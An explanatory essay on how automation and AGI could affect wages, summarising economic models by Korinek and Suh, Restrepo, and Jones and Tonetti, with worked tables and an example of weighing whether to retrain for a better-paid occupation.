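Technology that saves workers time can end a shortage only if demand for their work stays the same. The same technology can also create more work, as American radiologists found. Software can shorten a job but can't replace the worker if rules require one, as when an insurer requires a doctor to approve each scan or a school must have an adult in every classroom.

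### When pay rises and then falls

As machines take over more tasks, they can make the remaining human work more valuable at first and less valuable later. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) explains this with a model in which machines take over tasks in order of the computing power required, from least to most. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do every task people can do. In the model, all the tasks are necessary and can replace one another only to a limited extent.

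Let a be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of machinery and L the amount of labour. With Korinek and Suh's usual setting for how well one task can substitute for another, and a suitable choice of units,

output = 1 ÷ (a² ÷ K + (1 − a)² ÷ L)

pay = (output × (1 − a) ÷ L)²

The table uses nine units of machinery and one of labour.

| Share of tasks automated | Output | Pay |
|---|---|---|
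| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.2 |
| 60% | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 70% | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| 80% | 9.0 | 3.2 |
| 90% or more | 10.0 | 1.0 |

At first, automation puts idle machinery to use, so output grows quickly and people's work on the other tasks becomes more valuable. But workers who lose a task move to the remaining ones. By the time machines can do 90% of the tasks, the other 10% are so crowded that an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine. By then, pay has fallen by over three quarters from its peak.

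More machinery delays the fall in pay. With 19 units instead of nine, pay at 90% automation would be 3.6. Korinek and Suh describe a race between automation, which crowds people into fewer tasks, and investment, which makes each remaining task more valuable. They simulated four versions of this race.

| Scenario | Speed of automation | What happens to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks a year | Rises indefinitely |
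| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rises slightly, then collapses before the end |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapses after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapses, then starts to recover around year 9 |

With the settings in Korinek and Suh's model, pay can grow forever as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and it grows fastest at 9%. According to their revised abstract, there is always enough work for people if automation is slow enough. Once machines can do everything, pay collapses however much people invest.

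These results depend on what else is scarce and whether AI speeds up research. When Korinek and Suh added a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, wages peaked after about ten years even under business as usual. When they let AI speed up research, wages could recover after the collapse because each hour of work produced more.

The main model has no shortages because all workers have the same skills and move immediately to the remaining tasks. In reality, claims handlers cannot quickly become nurses. If most of them never do, nurses' pay could stay high for longer than the model predicts, and claims handlers' pay could fall sooner. Korinek and Suh reach a similar result when they give workers different skills. The shrinking group of workers who can do the hardest tasks earns more and more, while everyone else earns only what it would cost to use a machine instead.

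### Pay after AGI

Restrepo's model begins where those AGI scenarios end and assumes that computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Bottleneck work may include producing food and energy, while supplementary work may include hospitality, crafts and the work of judges.

Machines eventually take over all the bottleneck work, because it would otherwise hold back growth. People who still do this work alongside them earn exactly what the computing power to replace them would cost, and their pay can't rise above that.

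Some supplementary work may remain entirely human, but only because it pays less than automating it would cost. Restrepo explains that these jobs have so many available workers that using scarce computing power on them would be a waste.

This does not make workers poorer as a group. Restrepo imagines some of them setting up a separate economy without AGI and earning what they earned before. In a competitive market, their work outside that economy must be worth at least as much, because otherwise moving them there would raise total output. Average pay is therefore no lower than before AGI, although some people's pay may fall. The argument can fail if the separate economy would also need land or energy that AGI has made expensive. Labour's share of income still falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing while the amount of human labour doesn't.

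If computing power limits automation, machines replace people gradually and pay doesn't jump suddenly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each discovery takes effect immediately. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do then earn a large premium, which disappears when someone finds out how to automate the last of those tasks. The occupation with the fastest-rising pay could be the next to lose its premium, so high pay would be a poor guide to which career to train for.

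### Whether scarce human work will last

Only people can do some of the necessary work in Jones and Tonetti's weak-link simulation, where labour's share of income eventually reaches 100%, and in Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario. Restrepo assumes that machines can do all of the necessary work. The three papers mostly agree about what would follow in either case, so we cannot use their economics to tell which case is more likely. That depends on what machines will be able to do and what customers will accept.

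The strongest argument that human work will last is that some customers want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as priest and judge "nostalgic jobs", because society may choose to keep them human after machines can do them. Enough of these jobs could keep pay rising even after full automation became possible. But they add that the preference may weaken. If machines became clearly fairer than human judges, it would be hard to justify keeping human judges.

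Restrepo makes a similar argument about medicine, asking whether parents would refuse the best possible diagnosis for a sick child because it lacked "the human touch". Most presumably would not, so the argument seems convincing for diagnosis. It is weaker for company, which a patient may value partly because another person chose to spend time with him.

Customers' preference for human workers would not by itself create a shortage. If machines did all other work, millions of displaced workers could compete for the jobs in which customers preferred a person, and most of those jobs would need little training. Employers would run short only if the work required a rare skill, or if people had enough other income to turn it down. People are more likely to have that income in a rich economy that shares out the income from AI, as Restrepo suggests it might. Few people might then be willing to work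 as carers, even if many wanted a human to care for them.

### Deciding whether to retrain

Suppose a shop worker earns $20 an hour and could earn $30 in an occupation that is short of workers. At 2,000 hours a year, she would gain $20,000 annually. A three-year course without pay would cost her $120,000 in lost wages. If the better-paid work lasts, she would recover this in six years and should probably take the course unless she is close to retirement.

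Suppose a machine could replace her in the new occupation for $60 an hour, and that this cost falls by 15% a year, reaching $30 after a little over four years. Her pay then has to fall with it, and reaches the shop wage after almost seven years.

| Training | Lost wages | Extra pay before the premium disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | $120,000 | About $49,000 |
| Three months | $10,000 | About $104,000 |

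The long course is now a bad investment, but the short one is still very good. So someone who expects AGI within a few years can also respond to a shortage if she can qualify quickly or earn a wage while she learns. This calculation, like the earlier one of the training premium, assumes that her present job is safe.

In the burst of automation that Korinek and Suh model, the timing of training is harder to judge. Wages collapse and later recover, so someone who starts training during the slump could qualify just as human labour becomes scarce again. But she would have to pay for the course when wages were lowest, without knowing whether they would recover.
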